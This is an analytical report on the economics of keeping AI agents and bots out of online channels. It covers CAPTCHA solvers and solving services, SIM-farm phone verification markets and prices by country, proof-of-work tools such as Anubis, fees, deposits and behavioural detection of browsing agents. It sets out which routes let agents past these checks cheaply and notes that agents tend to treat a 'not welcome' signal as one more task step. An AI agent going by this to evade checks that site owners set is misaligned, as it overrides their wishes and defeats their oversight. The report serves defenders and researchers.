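Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, built a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters. It runs on the operator's own machine, with no fee per puzzle, and classified 85.4% of test images correctly. The fast part of the system had not been trained to recognise taxis, but after roughly two puzzles' worth of examples it recognised 96% of them. It recognised only 48% of boats, because boats vary so much in appearance and the researchers had only 11 pictures. In a simulated year-long contest, the site altered its images every month to fool the solver, and the solver recovered every time.

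This makes the 10 cents per pass in *COGNITION* out of date for recognition puzzles. The operator pays for a computer and electricity, and no longer has to write off $10,000 whenever the site changes its pictures. But the accuracy figure is per image, and a puzzle contains nine or more. If the solver had an independent 85.4% chance of classifying each of nine images correctly, it would get all nine right only 24% of the time. Its real success rate is probably higher, because the researchers made it choose among 16 kinds of object for every image, while in a live puzzle it has to look for only one.

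Salman and Bicakci tested reCAPTCHA images but none of the moving or draggable puzzles that Liu and colleagues designed, so the newer puzzles may still be expensive to solve with software. That would help a channel's owner only if there were no other way to solve them.

### The cheapest source sets the barrier

An operator can buy answers from workers, pay for a general AI model or run a specialised solver, and will use the cheapest option that is fast and accurate enough. The cost of getting past a CAPTCHA is therefore the price of that option. Making one option more expensive doesn't raise this cost while another adequate option stays cheap.

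| Source of the answer | Test | Approximate cost per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from Liu and colleagues | Puzzles designed against agents | $390,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, from Liu and colleagues | Puzzles designed against agents | $390 |
| GPT-5, from Wang and colleagues | Easy picture puzzles | Under $100 |
| Solving services, from Ousat and colleagues | Tests in common use | 10 cents to $5 |
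| Local solver, from Salman and Bicakci | reCAPTCHA images | No fee, only hardware and electricity |

People can solve the puzzles in the top two rows, so a solving service can pay workers to do it. Nobody seems to have published a price for this, but the labour cost is easy to estimate. At the 2010 wage of 30 cents an hour, a 31-second puzzle costs about a quarter of a cent in labour. At ten times that wage it costs 2.6 cents, or about 3 cents if the worker fails 15% of the puzzles. The service would add a margin, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the $390 for GPT-5.2 and well below the 40 cents for Gemini 3 Flash.

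A puzzle that no machine can solve therefore costs an operator whatever the cheapest capable person charges. The owner can raise that price by making the puzzle longer, but honest visitors must then spend the extra time too, and most of them value an hour at far more than a solving service pays for one. For someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, 31 seconds comes to 17 cents. Even the ordinary reCAPTCHA v2 test, which takes people 3.5 seconds on average according to *Dazed & Confused* (2023), uses about 2 cents of that person's time, at least four times what an operator pays to have it solved. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted ordeals to weigh more heavily on impostors, but this one weighs more heavily on honest visitors.

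A new puzzle gains the owner some time, because a solving service needs enough demand before it trains workers or writes software for an unusual test. That may be why only two of the seven services handled hCaptcha. A small forum with a homemade question might never attract a solving service. A popular site can't count on that, given how quickly services began selling solutions to Microsoft's cats-and-dogs puzzle.

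*ThermoCAPTCHA* argues that a puzzle's difficulty does not matter as long as a worker's answer is valid on someone else's computer, and proposes tying each answer to the device that requested it. Ousat and colleagues likewise advise sites to treat a solved CAPTCHA as weak evidence that a user is human and to make trust harder to transfer. Both proposals would make outsourcing harder, but limiting transfer would not stop an agent that solves the CAPTCHA on its own device.

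### Reasons to keep them anyway

A price of a tenth of a cent per solved CAPTCHA still stops anyone who expects to earn less than that from each one. Motoyama and colleagues thought CAPTCHAs might be enough on their own for many low-value sites, such as blogs with few readers. CAPTCHAs also stop automation whose operator didn't plan for them. A simple script that posts to every form it finds will fail at the first CAPTCHA unless someone has connected it to a solver, which may not be worth an afternoon's work for one obscure forum. Removing the CAPTCHA because serious operators can pass it would let these scripts back in.

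Low Entropy's *If you solve this CAPTCHA, you are not welcome here* compares a CAPTCHA to a door lock that a determined burglar could open anyway. But it also points out that if such a cheap lock keeps people out, what is behind it can't be worth much to them.

The essay also suggests that a CAPTCHA can work like a "keep off the grass" sign. An agent that meets one has good reason to think it isn't wanted, and its developer could have it turn back. One of the browser agents that Ousat and colleagues tested did refuse to fill in their login forms, citing concerns about getting around authentication. For a forum that wants to keep agents out, the sign may be more useful than the tenth-of-a-cent cost, because it can turn away an honest assistant working for a single user, whom no price would deter.

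However, a CAPTCHA is an unpleasant way to post a notice that bots aren't welcome. Low Entropy notes that it annoys everyone and shuts some people out, and favors a machine-readable request that human visitors never have to notice. The page includes a joke alternative, a series of tests that locks out anyone who passes them, on the theory that soon only bots will bother. The essay concedes that this would lock out patient humans too. It also observes that AI tends to do whatever its task requires, and an agent like that will treat the notice as one more step to complete.

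## How much protection does a phone number give?

Many platforms use phone binding, which ties each account to a phone number, usually by texting a code that the new user must type in. They do this because workers at solving services can solve a CAPTCHA within seconds, but nobody can make up a working phone number. Getting a number normally requires a SIM card, the chip that identifies a customer to a mobile network. Carriers charge for these cards, and in some countries they also ask for photo ID.

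Verifying a phone number is easier than solving a puzzle for most honest visitors, because they already own a phone and only have to read a code. An operator needs a new number for every account, since the platform can refuse numbers already in use. Friedman and Resnick wanted a first account to be nearly free and a second to be very expensive, and tying accounts to phone numbers looks like a rough version of that.

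### One card, hundreds of accounts

Each platform checks a phone number only against its own records, so a number that already has a Facebook account is still new to Telegram, Uber and every other service. SIM farms, which run many SIM cards together, exploit this weakness by selling the use of the same number once for each platform. Anton Dek, a Cambridge researcher who studies this trade, says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, he explains that vendors recover the cost of the card from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then make their profit on the many less popular services.

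The income from one card can come mostly from a few services, as a price list for Malaysian numbers shows. The list dates from 23 December 2025, and the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025) reposted it from a news report. Verifying a WhatsApp account cost $1.42, a Lalamove delivery account 80 cents and a Telegram account 66 cents. Facebook cost 18 cents, X 5 cents and Discord 1 cent. A vendor who sold one number once for each of the nine services listed would take in $3.38, including $2.88 from WhatsApp, Lalamove and Telegram. If the card cost $2, those three sales would more than pay for it, and even a one-cent Discord sale would add to the profit.

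When a forum asks for a phone number, an agent's operator therefore pays only what a vendor charges to receive one more text message on a SIM card that other customers have already paid for.

### Prices in 197 countries

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied these vendors as a market and tracked their prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. The figures in the right-hand column below come from simple division and don't account for failed attempts.

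| Country of the number | Average price per verification | Verifications for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 125,000 |
| UK | $0.10 | 100,000 |
| US | $0.26 | about 38,000 |
| Australia | $3.24 | about 3,100 |
| Japan | $4.93 | about 2,000 |

Even the Russian price is 16 times the highest price Ousat and colleagues found for having a service solve a CAPTCHA. But it is less than a tenth of the invented operator's break-even price of 90 cents at a 1% removal rate.

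If a channel accepts phone numbers from any country, an operator will buy them where they are cheapest. If it accepts only domestic numbers, the operator has to pay the domestic price. If a Japanese ministry required Japanese numbers and allowed one comment per number, $10,000 would buy about 2,000 fake comments. Under the same rule in Britain, it would buy something like 100,000, though the real figure would probably be lower, since such a large order could use up the cheapest stock and push the price up.

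The averages come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), a public website run by the same team. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a script collects the price and the number of verifications in stock from vendors' own listings, and the average gives more weight to listings with more stock. The team found 17 vendors and ranked them by web traffic, and the index draws on four of the larger ones at a time. The index leaves out one fairly large vendor that charged more and kept its listings behind a login, so the averages may be lower than what many buyers pay. The team also suspected several vendors of reselling other vendors' verifications, so some of the advertised stock may be counted more than once.

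### Why messaging apps cost more

Prices differ between platforms almost as much as between countries. The global average price was about 8 cents for Meta, 10 for X and Instagram, 11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 for Amazon, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

The most likely reason is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, which reveal their country. Jon Roozenbeek, who led the study with Dek, notes that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing. Buyers of Facebook accounts can therefore choose ones registered with the cheapest country's numbers, and vendors everywhere have to compete with that price. But someone who wants to pass for a local on WhatsApp needs a local number, even if local SIM cards are expensive.

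Demand alone doesn't explain the gap, because Facebook is one of the cheapest apps even though Dek counts it among those in high demand. WhatsApp and Telegram might be stricter about which numbers they accept, which would also raise prices. List prices can't distinguish between these explanations.

If visibility is the main reason, a channel could make fake accounts more expensive by displaying the country of each member's number. The Cambridge team recommends country labels for transparency, and X has introduced them. However, many of the vendors in the study sell ways around such labels, and a label would make some honest members look suspicious because they live abroad.

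### Numbers that a platform won't accept

The list price covers one attempt, and some attempts fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If both charged 10 cents and kept the money after a failure, a working account would cost an average of about 48 cents with the first and 11 cents with the second. Refunds would narrow that difference, but a failure can have other consequences. Dek says some platforms ban a visitor's network address after a failed registration.

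Much of the difference between the two vendors came from the kind of number they supplied. Businesses can rent virtual phone numbers in bulk from online services, with no physical SIM card for each number. These numbers are cheap, but the data attached to them often identifies the provider, and many platforms now block them. A number on an ordinary carrier's SIM card is much harder to distinguish from other customers' numbers.

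Google had used a similar defence a decade earlier. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues reported in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as other accounts. Ordinary email accounts then sold for $5 to $8 per thousand, so an account with a number would have cost between 5 and 80 cents, close to the range of verification prices in 2025.

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) followed the market in these accounts for ten months. The researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and, with Google's cooperation, examined a random sample of 300,000. They found sellers making heavy use of free internet telephone services, which undermined the assumption that a number costs money. Other accounts had short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, where the researchers suspected that groups of people were verifying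 accounts by hand. As these sources came into use, prices across the market fell by 30% to 40%, and they stayed down until Google penalised verifications from the carriers that sellers abused most.

The paper reports a correlation, so something else may have helped end the fall. Still, this is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of a countermeasure in this market, and the platform acted without any new law. The result also fits the 2025 test purchases. As with CAPTCHAs, the protection depends on the cheapest way in, which here is the cheapest kind of number the platform accepts.

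An owner who refuses virtual numbers will also turn away some honest people, including those who use a disposable number because they don't want to give a website their own. *Your Code is 0000* (Moreno, Matic and colleagues, 2023) describes free services that let people protect their privacy by receiving text messages at a disposable number when they open an account.

### From accounts to comments

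Operators can also spread the cost of a number by using each account repeatedly. In a 2022 study that Dek co-wrote, about €10 bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. That is 5 euro cents per comment, less than the 10 US cents it cost to verify one account on X during the later Cambridge study, so a seller could hardly profit by opening a new account for every comment.

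More recent purchases support this. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement to see how platforms respond, received more than 100,000 fake views, likes and other interactions from over 30,000 accounts, or about three per account. The centre's *Social Media Manipulation* reports that the platforms removed just over half of the accounts it identified, the highest rate in the series so far, but that fake engagement was still cheap and easy to buy. The accounts may well have served other customers too. A petition or consultation that allows one submission per number prevents this kind of reuse, so the operator has to pay the full price of a verification for each submission.

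### Reading elections from prices

Dek and colleagues also examined account prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram accounts. They think influence operations were probably buying local numbers for the two messaging apps, where a foreign number would expose them.

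The pattern fits that explanation, but a price can also rise because supply has fallen, for example if carriers or apps tighten their checks before an election. Sales figures would help to distinguish the two, since sales should rise if demand has grown and fall if supply has shrunk. Vendors publish prices and stock but not sales, and either change could reduce stock. Vendors might also raise prices before an election because they expect more customers. Even if demand did rise, the buyers could have been ordinary scammers taking advantage of a busy news period.

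A calm market doesn't rule out interference either. Dek says state-backed operators are hard to detect because they often have their own closed infrastructure, although the team suspects these operators outsource some work to smaller vendors.

The increases were too small to stop anyone. A 15% rise in the price of a $1.02 account adds about $150 to the cost of a thousand.

### What laws can reach

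The high prices in Japan and Australia are the main evidence that governments can make fake accounts expensive. The Cambridge team attributes them to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Because both countries have expensive cards and ID rules, the comparison doesn't show how far requiring ID would raise the price toward $4.93 in a country with cheap cards. It also doesn't show whether platforms in the two countries have fewer fake accounts. Dek thinks high prices probably reduce abuse, but an operator can still reach Japanese readers on X through an account with a British number.

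Russia took a more direct approach in 2025, with a law against registering accounts for third parties. By September, vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. This is the clearest sign that a law can take numbers off the market, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. An operator who had paid 8 cents for a Russian number could buy a British one for 10 cents, unless the account had to look Russian. BFM.ru's *Минцифры ужесточит реализацию сим-карт* (2026) reported around 1 October 2026 that the digital ministry planned to tighten SIM card sales.

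Britain has banned SIM farms under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The University of Cambridge dates the law to April 2025, but it was still a bill then. The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* had reported that the ban would start six months after Royal Assent, which would be the end of October. On 3 November, Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, quoted the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, as saying that the ban was "now in force".

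The Crime and Policing Bill defined a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards, at once or in turn, to make calls or to send or receive messages, according to techUK's *The Crime and Policing Bill Explained*. Possessing or supplying one is an offence, with an unlimited fine in England and Wales. The Home Office's *HO IA 1010 Measures Impacting on Business* describes exceptions for people who have a good reason or have made adequate checks. The government's response to an earlier consultation, *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud*, records respondents' concerns that the definition would catch legitimate users. The Home Office's July 2026 guidance for police and the public, *Possession and supply of SIM farms*, covers legitimate uses.

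The ban should make it riskier to run a farm in Britain, but it won't necessarily make British numbers scarce. Virtual numbers don't need a rack of cards, and someone could keep British cards in a device abroad. The Stack raised a similar doubt about scam calls, many of which are thought to come from overseas.

British policy mainly targets fraud, and some of the measures hardly affect fake accounts. In July 2026, Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators* reported that new rules from the telecoms regulator Ofcom make networks limit how many messages pay-as-you-go cards can send. The limit should hamper someone who sends thousands of scam texts, but cards used to verify accounts mostly receive texts containing codes.

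### Raids and the missing price data

In October 2025, police in Latvia also seized about 1,200 devices and 40,000 active SIM cards from a SIM farm, in an operation that Europol called SIMCARTEL. Europol estimated that the farm had helped customers open more than 49 million accounts. That is over 1,200 accounts per active card, though the farm had probably used many other cards before then.

The British action announced in November 2026 began with a new method the mobile company VodafoneThree developed with police to spot suspected SIM farms on its network. It led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen payment card details. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) quotes Nick Sharp of the National Crime Agency as saying that the farms let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts". But the case concerned text messages that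 tricked people into giving away their card details, and the announcement gave no figure for fake accounts. Jackson adds that recent investigations have found SIM farms in ordinary homes, which suggests that they are easy to set up again elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of prices before and after any of these measures. The data in the *Science* paper end in July 2025, before Russian numbers disappeared from sale and the Latvian raid took place, and well before the British ban. The Malaysian list is more recent, but it covers a single day in a different country. COTSI collects prices daily, and its researchers have suggested using it to track the effects of the British law.

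List prices alone could mislead them. If the ban drives out physical SIM cards and vendors offer virtual numbers at the same 10 cents, the index will hardly move even though far more attempts fail. A rise from 10 to 20 cents could reflect higher demand rather than the ban. Repeating the test purchases would show what a working British account costs, which is what matters to a channel's owner.

### A name behind every number

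A British requirement for photo ID might push prices towards the Japanese level, but it would affect everyone who buys a SIM card. Today a British forum that asks for a phone number may learn nothing else about a member who bought the card with cash. If registration were compulsory, the carrier would have a name for that number, and anyone who obtained both the forum's and the carrier's records, by court order or theft, could link the member's posts to that name.

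That is a serious loss for someone who writes under a pseudonym about an illness, an abusive partner or an employer's misconduct. It would also affect people who never post anywhere, since they too would have to register to own a phone. In return, the price of fake forum accounts would rise by an uncertain amount, and perhaps hardly at all on forums that accept foreign numbers.

ID rules also don't limit a person to one account unless they limit that person to one number. Someone can hold several SIM cards legally, or pay others to register them. A registered SIM card is nearly the reverse of Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope, because it records the owner's name but still lets them return with another number.

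## What do fees, deposits and computing puzzles achieve in practice?

A phone number costs an operator money because carriers charge for SIM cards. A channel's owner can also directly charge visitors a fee, hold a deposit from them or make their computers solve a puzzle. Puzzles appealed to researchers early on because they seemed to burden spammers without charging anyone money.

### Paying in computing time

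Proof of work originated in Dwork and Naor's (1992) *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, which proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle before the recipient's mail program would accept a message. A puzzle might take 10 seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Someone writing to a friend would barely notice the delay, but a computer that spends 10 seconds on every message can send only 8,640 a day.

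To solve one of their puzzles, the sender's computer must find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. This takes about a thousand multiplications if the prime has the length they suggested, but checking the answer takes only one. The computer builds each puzzle from the message, the recipient's address and the time, so the solution for one message can't be reused for another.

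Dwork and Naor's scheme let recipients exempt frequent correspondents from the puzzles. The sender of a conference announcement could instead pay a fee to an authority that knew a shortcut for solving them. Since the fee was only meant to deter junk mail, the authority could pass it on to the recipients.

*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler version, which Back had proposed in 1997 without knowing of their work. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. The sender's computer adds a number to the text and keeps changing that number until the hash begins with enough zeros. Guessing is the fastest method, so each extra binary zero doubles the average work, but checking an answer still takes one calculation. Servers can require more zeros when they are busier. Back acknowledged that the scheme favours people with fast processors.

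### The price of stopping spam

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard an email puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They first considered a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts a thousand days costs about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection, and they assumed that the spammer wanted to make $1 a day in profit from it. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. At that price, a machine has to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2, so the spammer would miss that profit if each email's puzzle took longer than 43 seconds.

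Many spammers used other people's infected computers instead and paid nothing for them. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million such machines. To bring spam down to 1% of the volume of legitimate email, the puzzle for each message had to take 346 seconds, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, well within either limit, but some people sent far more. Laurie and Clayton checked the logs of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Allowing for differences in computer speed, the 43-second puzzle would have stopped 0.62% of customers from sending their usual daily mail, and the 346-second puzzle 1.56%. Measured by the hour, the figures rose to 5% and 13%, because people often switch on a computer and send several messages at once, while a spammer's machine can work all night. These figures correct an arithmetic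 error in the version they first presented. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable for email.

Laurie and Clayton had assumed that every sender would get the same puzzle. Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, made the difficulty depend on the sender's record. A sender in good standing gets a 10-second puzzle. When a spam filter flags a message, the sender's next 14 messages take 350 seconds each. In their simulation, a spammer flagged 99% of the time spent an average of 349 seconds per message, while an honest sender wrongly flagged 1% of the time spent 52 seconds.

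Most of those 52 seconds come from the filter's mistakes. At a 1% error rate, an honest sender sends about 99 messages with easy puzzles between punishments and then 14 with hard ones, an average of 52 seconds per message. If the filter never made a mistake, the average would be 10 seconds. Shortening the punishment to 10 messages cut the honest sender's average to about 42 seconds and made almost no difference to the spammer.

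Missing some of the spam mattered much less. With puzzles of 20 and 370 seconds and a 10-message punishment, a spammer whom the filter caught only 60% of the time still averaged 348 seconds per message, because a single catch meant 370-second puzzles for the next 10 messages.

Newcomers start with the hard puzzle because an industry study had found that more than 95% of mail from unfamiliar addresses was malicious. A newcomer's first 14 messages would take about 82 minutes of computing. This work is a form of the dues Friedman and Resnick described. But Liu and Camp's evidence is a simulation that assumes everyone adopts the system at once, which never happened.

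### Anubis and the crawlers

Proof of work came back in 2025 as a defence against programs that copy websites to supply AI companies. The programmer Xe Iaso wrote a tool called Anubis after Amazon's crawler repeatedly overwhelmed a server hosting Iaso's code, according to Slashdot. Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reported in July 2025 that people had downloaded Anubis nearly 200,000 times, and that its users included UNESCO and the open-source projects GNOME and FFmpeg.

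Anubis runs in front of a website and gives each new browser a puzzle much like Hashcash's. At the default setting, the puzzle takes 65,536 guesses on average. A browser that solves it can then visit the site for a week without solving another.

In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated what the computing puzzles would cost a crawler. Ormandy used the 11,508 people who had bookmarked the Anubis project on the code-hosting site GitHub as a rough count of the websites using it. A small cloud computer that Google offers for free could make about two million guesses a second, so it could earn a week's access to all of those sites in six minutes, at a cost of approximately $0.

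That assumes one pass per site. In a forum discussion of the article, a commenter called Symbiote described more than a million requests from over 500,000 different addresses, and another commenter pointed out that such a crawler would need 500,000 passes. At Ormandy's speed, that would take 4.3 hours of computing for one site, or about 50,000 hours a week for every site on his list. If the small computer cost 1 cent an hour, the total would be $500 a week, which is no longer zero but is still a small expense for an AI company.

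A harder puzzle would raise the crawler's costs, but human visitors would notice the added delay first. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) gives these rough estimates for the default setting, which requires four zeros, and for the next setting up.

| Zeros required | Average guesses | Time for a dedicated program | Time in a browser | Wait a person notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds | 1 to 5 seconds |
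| 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 5 to 15 seconds |

The last column includes loading and reloading the page. If people solved 10 million of these puzzles a day and waited two seconds for each, together they would spend about 230 years waiting every year. Zakaria adds that the puzzle blocks text browsers and other software that can't run a page's scripts.

Website operators report better results. Ramblings of a Tampa engineer's *Anubis* (2026) describes a site with statistics for the video game Halo Infinite. The game had only about 2,000 players a day, but the site was receiving four million requests a day and kept going down. In its first six hours or so, Anubis challenged about 468,000 requests, and browsers solved 1,479 of the puzzles, or 0.3%. Server load fell sharply, and visitors who solved the puzzle waited an average of 367 milliseconds. Slashdot reports that about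 3.2% of requests to GNOME's code site got through.

The Finnish publishing services Journal.fi and Edition.fi had a similar experience. In a forum thread on *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, their operator reports 60% to 70% less traffic and no complaints from blocked visitors. Some people may have been blocked and left without complaining. The fall in traffic also created an unexpected problem for journals that must report visitor numbers when applying for funding.

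Even if solving the puzzle costs almost nothing, few crawlers did so, probably because most of them never tried. A simple crawler downloads a page's text without running its scripts, so it can't start the puzzle. Iaso says in *My responses to The Register* that Anubis raises a scraper's costs even when the site turns off proof of work, because the scraper has to run full browsers. On that account, requiring a browser does more to keep crawlers out than the arithmetic does. A CAPTCHA keeps out simple scripts in much the same way, until their operators prepare for it.

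*Anubis for Debian Server?* (Andy, 2025) mentions reports from August 2025 that scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles, and notes that the code host SourceHut had chosen a tool that doesn't need scripts. The administrator of kernel.org, which distributes the code of the Linux operating system, raised the difficulty to five zeros, but the crawlers solved those puzzles too. Posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, the administrator estimated that Anubis and an analysis of suspicious requests together blocked about 45% of all requests, but around seven million bot requests a day still got through and used about a third of the servers' capacity. *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* (Borisov) reports that kernel.org was considering offering fewer pages to crawl and limiting what anonymous visitors can do.

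### A puzzle on every comment

Proof of work suits a human-only channel even less, because a posted comment can earn far more than a copied page. The invented operator from earlier sections makes a profit of 0.9 cents per comment. At 1 cent an hour, Ormandy's small computer would have to work on a puzzle for 54 minutes to use up that profit. At the speed Zakaria assumes, an honest member's browser would need nearly four hours to solve the same puzzle.

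Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, argue that ordinary proof of work fails against agents because anyone with graphics processors or hijacked machines can solve it cheaply. They propose word puzzles instead. Each puzzle gives a series of clues, such as "Ancient epic that recounts the siege of Troy", and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. An AI model has to write out a lot of reasoning to find the word, which its operator pays for. Solving a puzzle cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating one.

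In a test on a live website, an agent solved all the puzzles in two to five minutes, while people took 11 minutes and solved only some of them. On a human-only forum, such puzzles would therefore mostly keep out the human members. They may suit a service that welcomes agents but needs to slow them down, and Kumar and colleagues suggest letting people skip the puzzles by proving who they are in some other way.

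### Charging money

An operator pays the same fee however fast its computers are, but everyone else has to pay it too. In slides from May 2004, Laurie and Clayton calculated that charging 1 cent per email would cost $91 billion a year. At the email volumes in their paper, honest senders alone would have paid that much.

In October 2023 X, formerly Twitter, began charging new accounts in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, reply or like, while reading stayed free. X's owner, Elon Musk, predicted that this would make the platform a thousand times harder to manipulate. Prices later collected by Dek and colleagues suggest a smaller effect. Verifying an X account by phone cost about 10 cents, so an extra dollar would make an account about 11 times as expensive.

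That could still be enough. The hypothetical operator breaks even at 90 cents per account when the platform removes 1% of accounts after each comment, so a $1.10 account loses money. If the platform removes only 0.5%, the break-even price rises to $1.80 and the operator makes a profit. With no removals, the account pays for itself after about 120 comments, or one every three days for a year. A fee works without detection only if it buys a limited number of actions, as a charge for each comment would.

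The number of new accounts can't show how well X's trial worked, because a fee also deters real people. A better test would compare the number of fake accounts, or the price of a ready-made account, between the trial countries and similar countries without a fee. Musk gave no such comparison in April 2024, when he said new users elsewhere would also have to pay.

The company's paid verification had already shown that a fee does little to prove who is behind an account. In November 2022 Twitter began selling its blue tick, previously given to accounts whose owners it had checked, for $8 a month. Within days, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Eli Lilly had to apologise, and Twitter suspended the sale. Eight dollars is far above the invented operator's break-even price, but it is very little to pay for a hoax that reaches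 the whole country.

Academic conferences have begun to charge as well. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, set a fee of $100 per paper but waived it if none of the authors had another paper under submission. Someone who submits 20 papers under one name therefore owes $2,000. This comes close to the free first account and expensive second one that Friedman and Resnick wanted. But the waiver depends on knowing who the authors are, because 20 papers under 20 invented names would all qualify for it.

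An owner can make submissions less rewarding instead of charging for them. The open-source project curl used to pay people who reported security flaws in its software, but it ended the payments in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. In the break-even formula, ending payments lowers the income from each action instead of raising the cost of an account. Honest newcomers can still submit reports for free, but skilled researchers lose their reward too.

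### Money that people get back

A deposit is meant to spare honest people the cost of a fee. In 2004 the economists Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed an "attention bond" for email. When a stranger writes, the recipient's mail system holds the message until the stranger puts up a small sum that the recipient chose in advance. The recipient then reads the message and either returns the money or keeps it.

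Senders usually have better information than any filter about whether a message is worth reading. Someone with a real reason to write expects to get the bond back and so loses little by posting it, while a spammer expects to lose nearly every bond. Loder and his co-authors showed that bonds in some cases leave recipients better off than a free filter that never makes a mistake, because bonds also pay recipients for the attention that unwanted messages waste. Their result comes from a theoretical model, though, so it can't show how often real recipients would keep money from people who had done nothing wrong.

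A forum could hold the deposit itself and keep it if moderators conclude that the member is an agent. Suppose the deposit is $5, and the forum wrongly accuses 1% of its human members and catches 60% of the agents. A person then loses 5 cents on average, and an agent's operator loses $3 per account. A flat fee would have to be $3 for everyone to cost the operator the same amount.

Although people lose 5 cents on average, 99 in 100 lose nothing and one loses $5. The fewer fakes there are, the larger the share of lost deposits that comes from innocent people. If 100 of 1,000 new members were fake, the forum would keep the deposits of 60 fakes and nine people. If only 10 were fake, it would keep the deposits of six fakes and about 10 people, so most of those it punished would be innocent.

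A deposit has to be about as large as a fee to deter the same operator. If the forum catches 1% of fakes after each comment, each comment costs the operator 1% of the deposit on average. For a 90-cent deposit, that is 0.9 cents, which is what the hypothetical operator earns per comment. With a larger deposit, the operator loses money on average with every comment, so closing the account early and asking for the deposit back doesn't help. But the forum has to hold the deposit until it has had time to check the last comment.

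The advantage over a fee shrinks quickly as detection gets worse. These are the average losses with a $5 deposit:

| Fakes caught | People wrongly accused | Average loss per person | Average loss per fake account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 5 cents | $3.00 |
| 60% | 10% | 50 cents | $3.00 |
| 20% | 10% | 50 cents | $1.00 |
| 10% | 10% | 50 cents | 50 cents |

A deposit spares people only when detection is good. In the last row, the forum can't tell people from agents at all, so the deposit is simply a $5 fee on one member in ten. A fee for each comment would still limit how many comments an operator could afford, although everyone would have to pay it.

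False accusations do more harm here than missed fakes, as they did in Liu and Camp's simulation. If the forum catches only half as many fakes, it can still take the same amount from the operator by doubling the deposit, but each wrongly accused person then loses $10. The forum also profits from every accusation it upholds. It could remove that incentive by giving the forfeited money to charity, but this wouldn't help the members it had wrongly accused.

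## Can detection still tell an agent from a person?

The more often the forum mistakes honest members for agents, the more a deposit costs them. Researchers can now tell agents from people almost perfectly in experiments, but the detectors that websites use do much worse. Even a good detector will flag more people than agents if only a small share of visitors are agents.

### From a visit to a score

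Typing, scrolling and pointer movements distinguish agents from people most clearly. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and posted to a forum on a purpose-built website. The students moved the pointer along a continuous path, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents pasted whole answers, and those that typed left average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

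A browser also gives a website technical details such as screen size, fonts and time zone. These can reveal an agent when they contradict each other or the agent's behavior. For example, one agent's browser reported that it was running on a Mac, but the agent pasted text with the Windows shortcut. However, an agent on someone's laptop usually reports that laptop's real details, so there is often no contradiction to find.

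A website can see a visitor's internet address and how the visitor's software sets up encryption. Many agents connect from data centres, where few people browse. But *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that agents running on a user's own computer had that user's address and its good reputation. Those that used ordinary Chrome also set up encryption much as Chrome does for a person. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that behaviour could still distinguish six agents whose network signals looked alike.

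An account's history can include its age, its past activity and any complaints about it. A company that supplies detection to many websites may have much more of this information than a single forum does.

To turn this evidence into a score, developers collect visits they know came from people and others they know came from agents, then describe each visit in numbers, such as the average gap between keystrokes. Wang and colleagues used 50 such numbers for behaviour and 418 for the browser. A program learns which combinations of numbers distinguish people from agents, then scores each new visit. The website's owner chooses the score at which to block a visitor or ask for more proof.

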